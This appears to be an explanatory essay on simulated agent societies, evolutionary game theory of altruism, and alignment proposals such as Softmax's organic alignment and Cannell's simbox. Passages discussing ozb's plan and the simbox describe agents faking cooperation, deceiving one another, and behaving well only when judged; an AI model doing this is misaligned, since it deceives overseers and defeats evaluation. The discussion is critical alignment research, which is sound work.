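# What simulated agent societies can and cannot show about learned altruism

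## Altruism, simulated societies and the question asked of them

A simulated society is a computer model in which many agents interact under fixed rules and their strategies change by selection, imitation or learning. Since the 1980s, researchers have used such models to study how behavior that helps others but disadvantages the helper can arise and last. Some people now want to use them to develop AI systems that help others, or to check whether a system designed to help others does so.

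A very small society of this kind might have 1,000 agents and two strategies. In each round the program pairs the agents at random. A helper loses *c* points, say 1, and its partner gains *b* points, say 3. A non-helper gives up nothing and keeps any points it receives. After the round the program picks some agents, compares each with another agent, and gives the lower-scoring agent the other's strategy.

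If the society starts with 900 helpers, a helper meets another helper about nine times in ten, so helpers average 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 points a round, while non-helpers average 2.7. Copying turns helpers into non-helpers, and by the time only 500 helpers remain, the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The gap is *c* whatever the mix, so the number of helpers keeps falling until none remain. The society's average score falls from 1.8 to 0.

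The non-helpers are free-riders: they benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. If the society had begun with a single non-helper, the takeover by non-helpers would have been an invasion, the spread of an initially rare strategy through a population that plays another. The situation is a social dilemma because each agent gains by not helping, yet all do worse if none help. The outcome depends heavily on the random pairing. Helping can spread where there is assortment, meaning that helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. For relatives, the condition is Hamilton's rule, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* gives as *c* < *b* × *r*, where *r* is relatedness.

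### Acts and motives, selection and learning

An altruistic act benefits another and leaves the actor worse off in some way, whatever the actor's reason for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists also define altruism by its effects, specifically those on reproduction, and that some of the most interesting cases are insects, which presumably have no intentions. An altruistic motive, by contrast, is caring about another's good for its own sake. People can have the motive and never act on it, or give generously to impress the neighbours. The 1,000 agents above have no motives, since each is only a score and a yes-or-no setting.

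A simulation like this can show altruistic acts spreading without revealing the agents' motives. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to build altruistic AI. In a world where helping always benefits the helper, an agent that helps for its own benefit and an agent that cares about others will do the same things. They will behave differently only when the rewards change.

Cooperation is a broader term than altruism. It means acting for the group's benefit, whether or not the actor also benefits in the long run, as it often does. A conditional cooperator helps only partners who have cooperated or whom it expects to cooperate. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. If the same two agents meet many times, what an agent gives up to help becomes something like an investment.

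Helping can enter a population through selection, in which individual agents stay the same but the mix shifts because some leave more copies than others, or through learning, in which an agent changes during its own lifetime. "Learned altruism" covers both, so long as nobody programmed the disposition to help by hand. Imitation falls somewhere between the two, and the modeller chooses the exact rule for it. *Coevolution of public goods game and networks based on survival of the fittest* lists several common rules under which agents copy winners, and objects that real people often cannot see what made someone successful and do not always imitate successful people.

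AI researchers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The designer chooses what the agent is rewarded for, which makes it less clear what counts as a "cost". If each agent is rewarded for the pair's total gain, known as a shared reward, then an agent that gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 3 loses a point but receives a training signal of +2. The act is altruistic when measured in points, but it is also the act that earns the agent the most reward.

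### Two games with numbers

Most simulations of helping build on one of two games. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, and in the simplified form given by *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* it is just the exchange already described: a cooperator pays *c* so that the other receives *b*, and a defector does neither. It is a dilemma whenever *b* > *c* > 0. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, one agent's payoffs are these:

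| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | *b* − *c* = 2 | −*c* = −1 |
| Agent does not help | *b* = 3 | 0 |

An agent scores one point more by not helping, whatever its partner does. But if neither agent helps, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would each get if both helped.

The public goods game extends this to a group. *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* describes a typical version, played on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each cell holds at most one individual. In every time step, each individual produces between 0 and 10 units of a public good, which the program divides equally among the individual's own cell and the eight around it. An individual's fitness is *b* for every unit it receives minus a cost *c* for every unit it produces.

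Suppose again that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that the grid is full and that everyone produces 9 units. Each individual then receives 9 units, worth 27 points, loses 9 points by producing, and ends with 18. If one of them stops producing, it still receives a unit from each of its eight neighbours, worth 24 points in total, and loses nothing. It ends up 6 points better off, and each neighbour drops from 18 to 15.

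The size of the group matters a good deal. A producer gets back only *b*/*N* for each unit, where *N* is the number of individuals who share it, so the dilemma exists when *b*/*N* < *c* < *b*. In a group of two, each unit returns 1.5 points to its producer at a cost of 1, and there is no dilemma at all. With nine sharers the return is a third of a point, and with a hundred it is 0.03. (This holds for goods that get thinner as more people share them. A lighthouse is different.)

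### Proposals to grow altruism in a simulation

Altruism in simulated societies matters beyond biology and economics because people plan to develop AI systems from these simulations. They hope to solve alignment this way, which is roughly the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what other agents, and above all humans, would want it to pursue.

Some proposals would let altruism emerge from training many agents together. The main current version comes from Softmax, an independent research lab. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the flourishing of the group. The analogy is to an animal's body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but serve the same organism. Softmax trains agents by reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. It wants to align small groups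 first, then treat each group as a larger agent and align those, and repeat this until the agents can enter the same kind of relationship with humans.

Softmax argues for this route mostly by criticizing the alternative, control. It says most AI labs try to control their systems through rules or obedience to some person. Control fails when the rules or the person are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter, so it works best on weak systems, where it matters least. An agent that has learned to align itself should instead get better at it as it grows more capable.

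In Metta AI, the lab's open-source grid world, agents collect diamonds, convert them to energy at charging stations and spend the energy at a "heart altar" for reward. They can attack others and steal from them, raise shields, or share what they have. Each pair of agents has a kinship score, ranging from close kin to strangers, and a reward-sharing mechanism imitates family bonds. The hypothesis is that social dynamics "akin to love" are crucial to making AI cooperative. In *Metta Learning*, a summary of a talk on the approach, David Bloomin traces the reward sharing to kin selection and expects it to lead to general intelligence as well as cooperation.

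This makes the altruism somewhat less emergent than it sounds. If an agent receives half of what its kin earn, giving up 1 point so that a relative gains 3 brings it a net reward of half a point, and the designers set that fraction. A later shift from helping for reward to caring regardless of reward might be truly emergent. Softmax calls cooperation through trade and game theory "the seed of care that can develop over time into full alignment". That is a hypothesis about motives that would need evidence from the simulated societies.

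*Half-baked alignment idea* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer ozb, proposes a rougher plan to train agents in a world where intelligence varies widely, getting food takes several agents, and nearly every agent can expect to eventually meet a much smarter one. Weak agents can band together against a strong one. ozb hopes that agents will learn to respect those less intelligent than themselves because they want the same respect from those more intelligent. Comparing the plan with Cannell's, ozb wrote that the models should learn morals from evolutionary pressures or rewards, designed with game theory to favour cooperation.

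Commenters pointed out that an agent that can still update its beliefs after training may notice that it does well in the real world without cooperating. In a realistic world, it can also look cooperative while making little effort, and if agents reward one another for seeming friendly, they may end up in an arms race of deception. ozb answered that genuine altruism is hard to fake, which is why humans evolved some of it. That may be true, but it depends on how good the other agents are at spotting fakes, and the worst case is a system much smarter than its partners. Commenters also discussed whether good treatment of fellow agents would carry over to humans at all.

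A similar plan, *Simple alignment plan that maybe works*, would put a smart, fast agent in a world where it can survive only by helping. One reply was that evolution aligns creatures only with reproduction. The designer would have to make agreement with human values the only way to reproduce, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the alignment problem. I would add that in bodies, which Softmax takes as its model, some cells turn cancerous even though they all descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly identical genes, which is about as strong as assortment gets.

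### Cannell's proposal to design altruism and test it in a simulation

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes that engineers build the altruistic mechanism, guided by what they can learn from brains, and use simulated worlds to test and improve it. (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) In a footnote, he rules out any "blind genetic evolutionary process", because evolution proceeds by breaking things and needs only some of its offspring to turn out well.

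Cannell's agents start out selfish. Their first drive is empowerment, roughly the ability to steer their own future, because Cannell doubts that anything could learn to navigate a complex world without a drive of that kind. An agent that grows up among others has to predict them, so it forms a model of what they want. Cannell thinks this model will form without being designed in. The difficulty is connecting it to the agent's own goals, because nobody can say in advance where it will form among billions of learned connections.

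He thinks evolution solved the same problem through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. A crude inborn circuit fires in roughly the same situations as the learned one, and this correlation can be used to locate the learned one. Babies, for instance, have an inborn face detector that is hardly more than a smiley-face detector, but it is good enough to locate the far better face circuits that develop later. An AI designer could do something similar for "what the others want", then let that goal gradually replace the selfish one. The timing is delicate because an agent that switches too early may never learn enough about others, while one that switches too late is already powerful and selfish.

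The tests take place in a "simbox", a sealed simulated world whose inhabitants do not know it is simulated. They have no concept of computation, and magic takes the place of technology. Human judges score how the agents treat each other, but the agents never see the scores, so they cannot behave well just to please the judges. Cannell would also exclude religions with a last judgement, because an agent that expects a reward after death has a selfish reason to be good. In the most ambitious version, the winning agent must either give up its life to revive and empower everyone else, or keep power while the others stay dead. That choice comes much closer to testing motive than any count of helpful acts does.

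Cannell argues on engineering grounds for testing AI in simulation. Nations already simulate nuclear weapons and carmakers simulate cars, and he considers human-level AI probably more dangerous than either.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, likes simboxes and wants people to start building the tools for them. But he objects that the features that make them safe also make them unlike the outside world. An agent that has never heard of computation is in a very different position from one that has, so the same training procedure might produce a well-behaved agent in the box and a dangerous one outside it. Cannell replied that human altruism hardly changed between people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000. This is some evidence that a working mechanism can survive a large change in culture. But both groups had the brain that evolution had already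 built, and it remains an open question whether engineers can build a new mechanism that is equally robust.

Byrnes argues that simbox results are more trustworthy when designers understand why their agent should be altruistic, because they can then also work out how it might fail and put those situations into the simbox. They have much less reason to trust the result if they just tried things until an agent behaved well. He would treat simboxes as "an extra layer of protection" on top of other reasons for confidence.

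### What a simulation would have to show

Softmax's and ozb's plans depend on the simulated world producing altruism, so any finding about when simulated helping arises or collapses bears directly on them. Cannell instead needs good behaviour inside the simulation to predict good behaviour outside it. Both approaches need the altruism to survive three tests.

The first test is to add more agents. Help that lasts among ten neighbours may not last among ten thousand strangers, and the arithmetic of public goods gives one reason why. The second is to add exploiters, which can be free-riders that arise by mutation or come from outside, or agents that have learned to look cooperative. The last is to move the agents out of the simulation, where they face partners, payoffs and surroundings they never met in training. Researchers can approximate this with a held-out test, which uses partners or settings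 kept back from training.

The easiest claim for a simulation to support is that something is possible, because one working model is enough. For example, the grid study with the nine-way split suggests that agents need not help less when helping requires a greater sacrifice, and one such case is enough to refute the rule that they always do.

To show that helping depends on some condition, the modeller has to switch that condition on and off while keeping everything else the same, as one could do with random pairing in the society of 1,000. Even then, the result is specific to the set-up. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* derives different critical ratios of *b* to *c* for populations on networks, in a space of traits and in overlapping sets.

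The AI proposals depend on the claim that altruism learned in a simulation will also appear elsewhere. Simulation runs alone cannot establish this, however many there are, without evidence that the conditions that produced the altruism also hold in the new setting. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*, which in late 2026 invited people to enter their coding agents in leagues of multiplayer games, makes this kind of claim when it promises that skills such as cooperation and negotiation "carry into the real world". Good results in the leagues would not be enough to support that promise.

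Six failures are worth watching for:

- Free-riders invade a population of helpers and take it over.
- Conditional cooperators drift into helping everyone, since nobody around them defects, and the next free-rider finds no resistance.
- Cooperation declines as the group grows.
- The result is a modelling artefact, produced by an incidental rule of the program and not by the mechanism that gets the credit.
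- Help stops at the edge of the in-group, whether that means kin, a marked group or fellow agents.
- Agents that cooperate well with their training partners fail with unfamiliar ones.

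## Mathematical conditions for altruism to spread and last

In the society of 1,000 agents, helping died out because helpers were no more likely than anyone else to have a helpful partner. Hamilton's rule gives the amount of assortment that would have saved them. To derive it, suppose that each agent spends a fraction *r* of its meetings with relatives that use its own strategy, and the rest with random members of the population, of whom a fraction *x* are helpers. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out the average payoffs, which simplify to:

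- Helper: *r*(*b* − *c*) + (1 − *r*)(*bx* − *c*)
- Non-helper: (1 − *r*)*bx*

The helper's payoff minus the non-helper's is *rb* − *c*, because the terms in *x* cancel. Helpers therefore outscore non-helpers whenever *rb* > *c*, whether helpers are rare or common. With no assortment, *r* is 0 and helpers score *c* less than non-helpers, as they did in the society of 1,000.

From here on, the examples use *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, so *r* has to exceed 0.2. Helpers come out 1.5 points ahead with full siblings (*r* = 1/2) but fall 0.375 points behind with cousins (*r* = 1/8).

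Helping still costs the helper a point on every occasion. Helpers do better on average only because they keep better company, and family is just one possible reason for that. Agents that copy their neighbours, or whose offspring settle nearby, will also tend to meet their own kind. (The exact genetics of sexually reproducing animals takes more work than this.)

### Five conditions worked with the same numbers

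Nowak gives a condition of this sort for each of five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Condition | Symbols | With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r*: relatedness | *r* above 0.2 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w*: chance that the same two agents play another round | *w* above 0.2 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q*: chance of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* above 0.2 |
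| Networks | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: number of neighbours each agent has | fewer than 5 neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups | *n* less than 4*m* |

In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly. Nowak compares tit-for-tat with always defecting, assuming agents make no mistakes. A pair plays 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A defector gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector therefore does worse than the others if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and tit-for-tat players earn 40 points from each other while a defector gets 5 from them.

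That is a condition for reciprocity to last once it is common. It is harder for reciprocity to get started, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses a point to every defector it meets and never earns it back. With *w* = 0.9 and random pairing, tit-for-tat does better than defection only when it makes up more than 1/36 of the population, or about 3%. With *w* = 0.3, the threshold is 58%. If the game is long enough, a little assortment lets tit-for-tat spread even when it is rare. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) makes this point about pairs in general. In the ten-round game, rare tit-for-tat players can spread if one in 40 of their meetings is with another tit-for-tat player.

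Indirect reciprocity relies on reputation instead of the partner's memory. A cooperator helps everyone except those it knows to be defectors. If it recognizes a defector with probability *q*, defectors collect an average of *b*(1 − *q*) from each cooperator, while cooperators earn *b* − *c* from one another. Defectors therefore do worse than cooperators in a population of cooperators when *q* > *c*/*b*. Multiplying every payoff in the repeated game by 1 − *w* gives the same payoffs as this game, with *w* in place of *q*, so rare cooperators have the same difficulty getting started.

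In Nowak's model, reputations are either good or bad, and cooperators always help other cooperators. This works only if an agent that refuses to help a known defector doesn't get a bad reputation for it. Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had exactly analyzed the realistic case, where people hold private and differing opinions of the same person.

Population size affects *q*. If each agent can keep track of 100 others, *q* is 0.25 in a population of 400, which is high enough for reputation to sustain helping. In a population of 1,000, *q* is 0.1 and helping fails.

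In Nowak's model of group selection, individuals reproduce within their group in proportion to their fitness. A group that reaches its maximum size *n* occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies. Defectors gain on cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. A single cooperator has better odds of taking over than a mutant with no effect on fitness if (*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1) > *b* + *cn* − *c*, where *m* is the number of groups. The left side measures cooperators' advantage between groups, and the right side measures their handicap within them. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and 20 groups of up to 40 members, the left side is 76 and the right side is 44, so selection favours cooperation. If the groups can hold 100 members, the right side rises to 104 and selection opposes cooperation.

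The condition in the table is the simplified form for many groups. It also requires that groups rarely split, that the game has only a slight effect on reproduction, and that nobody moves between groups. Migration adds a term *μ*, the average number of migrants a group accepts over its lifetime, so *b*/*c* must exceed 1 + *μ* + *n*/*m*. For the 20 groups of 40, this means altruism spreads only if a group accepts fewer than two migrants, on average, over its lifetime.

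*Simulation of group selection models*, an account of a project that began in the late 1980s, describes simulations with fewer simplifying assumptions. They included migration between islands, the exclusion of outsiders and wars over territory. Altruism won only under very restrictive conditions, which some insects and parasites meet but humans probably never did. In the insect model, a gene for altruism spread widely only where a gene for excluding outsiders was already common. This fits the migration term in Nowak's condition and suggests that limiting altruism to the in-group can help make it possible.

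Nowak also shows that his group-selection game has the same structure as the kin-selection game, with relatedness *r* = *m*/(*m* + *n*). Twenty groups (*m*) of 40 members (*n*) correspond to a relatedness of 1/3. Cooperators in such a population need not be family, but reproduction within groups brings them together as kinship would.

### The network rule and the order of births and deaths

On a network, agents interact only with their neighbours, and helpers can survive in clusters. A helper loses *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*. Under Nowak's rule, helping can spread if *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours per agent. The rule comes from an approximation for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, though simulations suggest it also works well on irregular networks.

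It assumes weak selection, meaning that an agent's payoff barely affects its reproduction. Fitness is 1 − *ω* + *ωP*, where *P* is the payoff and *ω* is much smaller than 1. With *ω* = 0.01, an agent with a payoff of 4 has a fitness of 1.03, and one with a payoff of 0 has a fitness of 0.99. An AI designer who trains agents mainly on their scores applies much stronger selection than this.

Selection can also "favour" a helper that will probably die out. A mutation that makes no difference to survival or reproduction takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*, and a helper counts as favoured if its chance is any higher. In a population of 1,000, that baseline is 0.1%, so a helper with a 0.2% chance of taking over would be favoured.

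The effect of clustering is equivalent to a change in payoffs under random mixing. A helper facing a non-helper gets *H* − *c* instead of −*c*, and the non-helper gets *b* − *H* instead of *b*, where

*H* = [(*b* − *c*)*k* − 2*c*] / [(*k* + 1)(*k* − 2)].

With four neighbours, *H* is 1.4. A helper then earns 4 against a helper and 0.4 against a non-helper, while a non-helper earns 3.6 against a helper and 0 against a non-helper, so helping is better against both. With five neighbours, *H* equals *c* and neither strategy has an advantage. With eight neighbours, *H* drops to about 0.56 and not helping is better against both.

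All this holds for death-birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets the rule as social learning, in which a random agent reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy fitter neighbours.

Under imitation updating, an agent reconsidering its strategy may keep its current one instead of copying a neighbour's. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the threshold for this rule as *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. If each agent has four neighbours (*k* = 4), *b*/*c* must exceed 6, compared with 4 under death-birth updating. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and all else equal, selection therefore favours helping under death-birth updating but opposes it under imitation updating.

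Birth-death updating is even worse for cooperation. Fitter agents anywhere in the population are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out that this rule differs from death-birth updating only in the order of the two events, yet under it network structure can never favour cooperation. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved that, with weak selection, this holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on a network where all agents have the same number of neighbours.

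The likely reason is local competition. Under birth-death updating, an agent that helps its neighbour raises the neighbour's chance of reproducing, and the neighbour's offspring may replace the helper. Under death-birth updating, a helper competes for an empty place mostly with agents two steps away, which it hasn't helped.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules for replacing agents on isothermal graphs, which are, roughly, networks where every position is equally exposed to replacement. The rules differ in whether birth or death comes first and whether fitness affects births or deaths. Cooperation can succeed under the two rules that pick the first agent at random and then select one of its neighbours according to fitness. Under the other two, the first agent is selected from the whole population according to fitness, and the network does not affect which strategy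 weak selection favours.

Real populations don't alternate strictly between one birth and one death. Zukewich and colleagues therefore find it troubling that the effect of structure depends on a rule chosen for the modeller's convenience, and they propose a mixed process. Simulations of altruism on networks should at least report results under several updating rules, because the rule itself can be a modelling artefact.

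### What group size does

Most of the conditions above concern pairs. In a public goods game that multiplies contributions by *k* and shares them equally among *n* players, a contributor gets back *k*/*n* of each unit it gives. (This *k* has nothing to do with neighbours.) With *k* = 2:

| Players | Return on one unit | Net cost to the contributor | Relatedness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
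| 64 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.492 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.498 |

If everyone contributes, each player gets back 2 units for every unit they contribute, whatever the group size. The last column applies Hamilton's rule to the contributor's net cost and the other players' total gain.

Increasing the group from 4 players to 64 almost doubles the net loss from contributing, but increasing it from 64 to 256 hardly changes it. This loss therefore can't fully explain why very large groups have trouble cooperating. However, the effect of one player on any other keeps shrinking as the group grows. A player who stops contributing reduces each other player's payoff by half a unit in a group of 4 and by less than a hundredth of a unit in a group of 256.

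Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed a more serious problem with reciprocity in their 1988 paper *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the defector, but in a group it also punishes the other cooperators. If it keeps cooperating, it rewards the free-riders.

A group version of tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, and afterwards only if at least a threshold number of members, *θ*, cooperated in the previous round. With a high threshold, one or two free-riders end cooperation for the whole group, themselves included, so free-riding is a poor strategy once cooperators are common. But when cooperators are rare, they almost never find themselves in a group that reaches the threshold. A low threshold makes it easier for cooperation to start, but lets free-riders benefit from the others' cooperation. The 1988 analysis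 suggested that reciprocity can't get started in larger groups unless the members are closely related.

Boyd and colleagues later concluded that this was somewhat too pessimistic. The 1988 model fills groups with members who each have the same relatedness to the others, as if by separate draws. In real populations relatives come in clumps, so if two members of a group share a gene by descent, a third is more likely to share it too. Their 2014 model has bands drawn from larger ethnolinguistic groups, with some migration between those groups. Putting *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and a relatedness of 0.1 into their formulas gives the following for rare cooperators, where *b* is the total benefit of one contribution, shared equally among the band:

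| Band size | Cooperators needed (*θ*) | Chance that a cooperator's band has enough | Average rounds needed for cooperators to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 24% | more than 1.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 880 | about 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 13% | about 6 |
| 40 | 32 | 1 in 69,000 | about 8,600 |

If members were drawn independently, the chance of getting 8 cooperators in a band of 10 would be about 1 in 330,000, so clumping helps a great deal. The strict strategy still does much worse in larger groups. Fifteen rounds is a modest requirement, but most people would not live long enough to play 8,600 rounds with the same 40 people.

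The tolerant strategies settle into a mixture in which a minority of cooperators supports a majority of free-riders, and even that requires relatedness at the high end of the estimates for human foragers. Boyd and colleagues describe their model as a best case because successful groups in it can grow. If every group contributes equally to the next generation regardless of how well it does, altruism can't evolve, because local competition cancels the benefit much as it does under birth-death updating.

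### No pure strategy resists every combination of invaders

The condition *w* > *c*/*b* protects tit-for-tat against agents that always defect, but it doesn't cover other possible strategies. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* and earlier papers, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies could be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using one would resist rare invaders. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy has this property. A pure strategy prescribes a definite move after every possible history of play.

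For example, a population of tit-for-tat players with *w* = 0.9 might include a few agents playing tit-for-two-tats, which defect only after two defections in a row. Agents using either strategy cooperate with each other from the start and earn 40 points in every pairing, so selection favors neither. That changes if some suspicious agents appear, which play tit-for-tat but open with a defection. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious agent keep retaliating in alternate rounds, which earns the tit-for-tat player about 18 points. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the opening defection, settles into cooperation and earns 35.

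As long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious agents, tit-for-two-tats will replace tit-for-tat. An agent that defects every other round can then invade, because it never triggers retaliation and earns about 45 points while the residents earn 40.

A population that uses one pure strategy and never makes mistakes goes through only one history of play, so selection does not act on what its members would do after any other history. Mutants that differ only in those responses score the same as the residents and can become common by chance. The presence of a third strategy may then give them an advantage. A tit-for-tat population can drift to unconditional helping in this way, and simulated populations often cycle among tit-for-tat, unconditional helping and defection.

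Defection has the same weakness. In a population of defectors, the suspicious agents do exactly as well as permanent defectors. But if a few tit-for-two-tats players appear, a suspicious agent earns 41 points from each of them, while a permanent defector earns 9.5.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can be stable if agents always have some chance of making a mistake. Every possible sequence of moves then occurs occasionally, so selection acts on how a strategy responds to each one. A pure strategy can be stable under these conditions if it is the best response to itself after every sequence.

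Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this requirement. When a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, an agent that retaliates sets off the same alternating exploitation. Ignoring any further mistakes, it can expect about 22 points from then on, compared with 40 if it forgives. Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat meets the requirement. Unconditional defection also meets it.

That second result makes mistakes much less reassuring, because they can stabilize the absence of cooperation as well as cooperation itself. Which one a population ends up with depends on where it starts and what happens along the way. The result also requires mistakes to keep happening. A simulation with perfectly accurate agents lacks this protection, so a designer who removes noise to make the agents more reliable could also make their cooperation unstable.

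### Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour

Punishment avoids the main defect of reciprocity in groups, because agents can punish individual free-riders while still cooperating with everyone else. If a member loses 1 point by contributing, and the others together take 3 points from anyone who doesn't contribute, then each member does better by contributing, whether the group has 4 members or 256.

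But the same comparison holds whatever the rule requires, whether or not it benefits the group. If members must burn a point's worth of food, or give up a point to harm a neighbour, a member still loses 1 point by obeying and 3 by disobeying. Boyd and Richerson drew this conclusion in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Boyd and colleagues later wrote that repeated interaction with rewards and punishments can stabilise behaviour ranging from helping to "ruthless spite".

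Punishing usually harms the punisher too. Punishers provide a public good, and members who contribute but leave the punishing to others can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). If punishing brings private benefits that outweigh this harm, it may spread at first, but it can't become more than modestly common. The 1992 paper's solution was a moralistic strategy, which punishes those who break the rule and also those who fail to punish. When agents with this strategy are common, an agent that shirks either duty is heavily punished. But a lone punisher in a group of 64 has 63 offenders to deal with, so it is again much easier to explain how the strategy lasts than how it starts.

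A stable outcome is therefore weak evidence that a simulated world tends to produce altruism. Boyd and colleagues argue that a theory of cooperation must also explain why populations are likely to arrive at mutually beneficial behaviour rather than one of the many other stable outcomes. The same problem applies to ozb's plan to have weaker agents band together and enforce respect for the less intelligent. The agents might enforce something useless or cruel with equal success, and a designer would have to run the simulation many times from different starting conditions to find out how often each outcome occurs.

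### Conditions that must persist

In all of these models, altruism lasts only while something outside the helpers keeps returning enough of the benefit to them or their kind, no matter how widely it has already spread. Suppose helpers have taken over a population where *r* is 0.3, which gives them an advantage of half a point. If *r* then falls to 0.1, perhaps because the agents start to travel, helpers are half a point behind, and the first free-rider to appear will spread.

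A small amount of mixing can be enough to eliminate unconditional helping. In the grid model that Paul Smaldino wrote for the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*, unconditional helpers died out when each agent had a small chance, apparently well below one in ten, of swapping places with a random agent at each step. Tit-for-tat players in the same model could survive complete mixing as long as each pair played several rounds, because they depended on repetition instead of fixed neighbours. Anyone who moves agents out of a simulation therefore needs to know which condition supported their altruism and whether the new setting still provides it. The formulas predict what will happen to the helpers only if selection or training continues there, because they describe how strategies spread, not how an agent that no longer changes behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

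The formulas also contain nothing about motive. Hamilton's rule is a clear example because Nowak derives it in two ways. In the version above, agents count only their own payoff and meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In the other, which comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, agents meet at random within a population of relatives, and each adds *r* times its partner's payoff to its own. A helper's advantage over a non-helper is again *rb* − *c*, whatever the partner does.

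As a description of psychology, the second version looks like concern for a relative, while the first involves no concern for anyone. Softmax's reward sharing resembles the second. Both versions lead to helping under the same condition, so an observer who sees helpers spread when *rb* exceeds *c* cannot tell from that whether any of them cares.

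## Simulated populations playing repeated games

The condition *w* > *c*/*b* compares tit-for-tat with a single rival. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod compared many more strategies by inviting people to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each player scored 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. The program with the highest average score won.

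The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, and it won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, which tit-for-tat also won. In the second tournament, each pair played five matches of different lengths. Entrants did not know the lengths in advance, so they could not plan to defect in the last round.

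Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. It won Axelrod's tournaments by cooperating with most of the other strategies and losing little to the rest. Axelrod pointed out that it was never the first to defect, retaliated at once, resumed cooperating as soon as its partner did, was not designed to outscore its partner, and was easy to understand.

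### How the winner depends on the field

Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, a magazine account based on interviews, notes that tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, where it came 24th. Other entrants had written programs that exploited it by defecting every other round.

Luck mattered too, since many entries made some of their moves at random. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original run, won 31%. It resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of a run of retaliation.

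About 75% of all moves in these re-runs were cooperative. Entrants in the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it, so tit-for-tat faced unusually cooperative opponents. Knight and colleagues then added 209 strategies from a modern library. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Seven of the top eight were strategies that researchers had produced by automated training, and they seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker opponents. Their training had included many of these opponents, so this was not a held-out test.

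### One mistake in a tit-for-tat match

Axelrod's programs always made the move their rules specified. In the match below, two tit-for-tat players cooperate (C) until the first player defects (D) by accident in round 3. Points are in brackets.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C (3) | C (3) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) |
| Second player | C (3) | C (3) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) |

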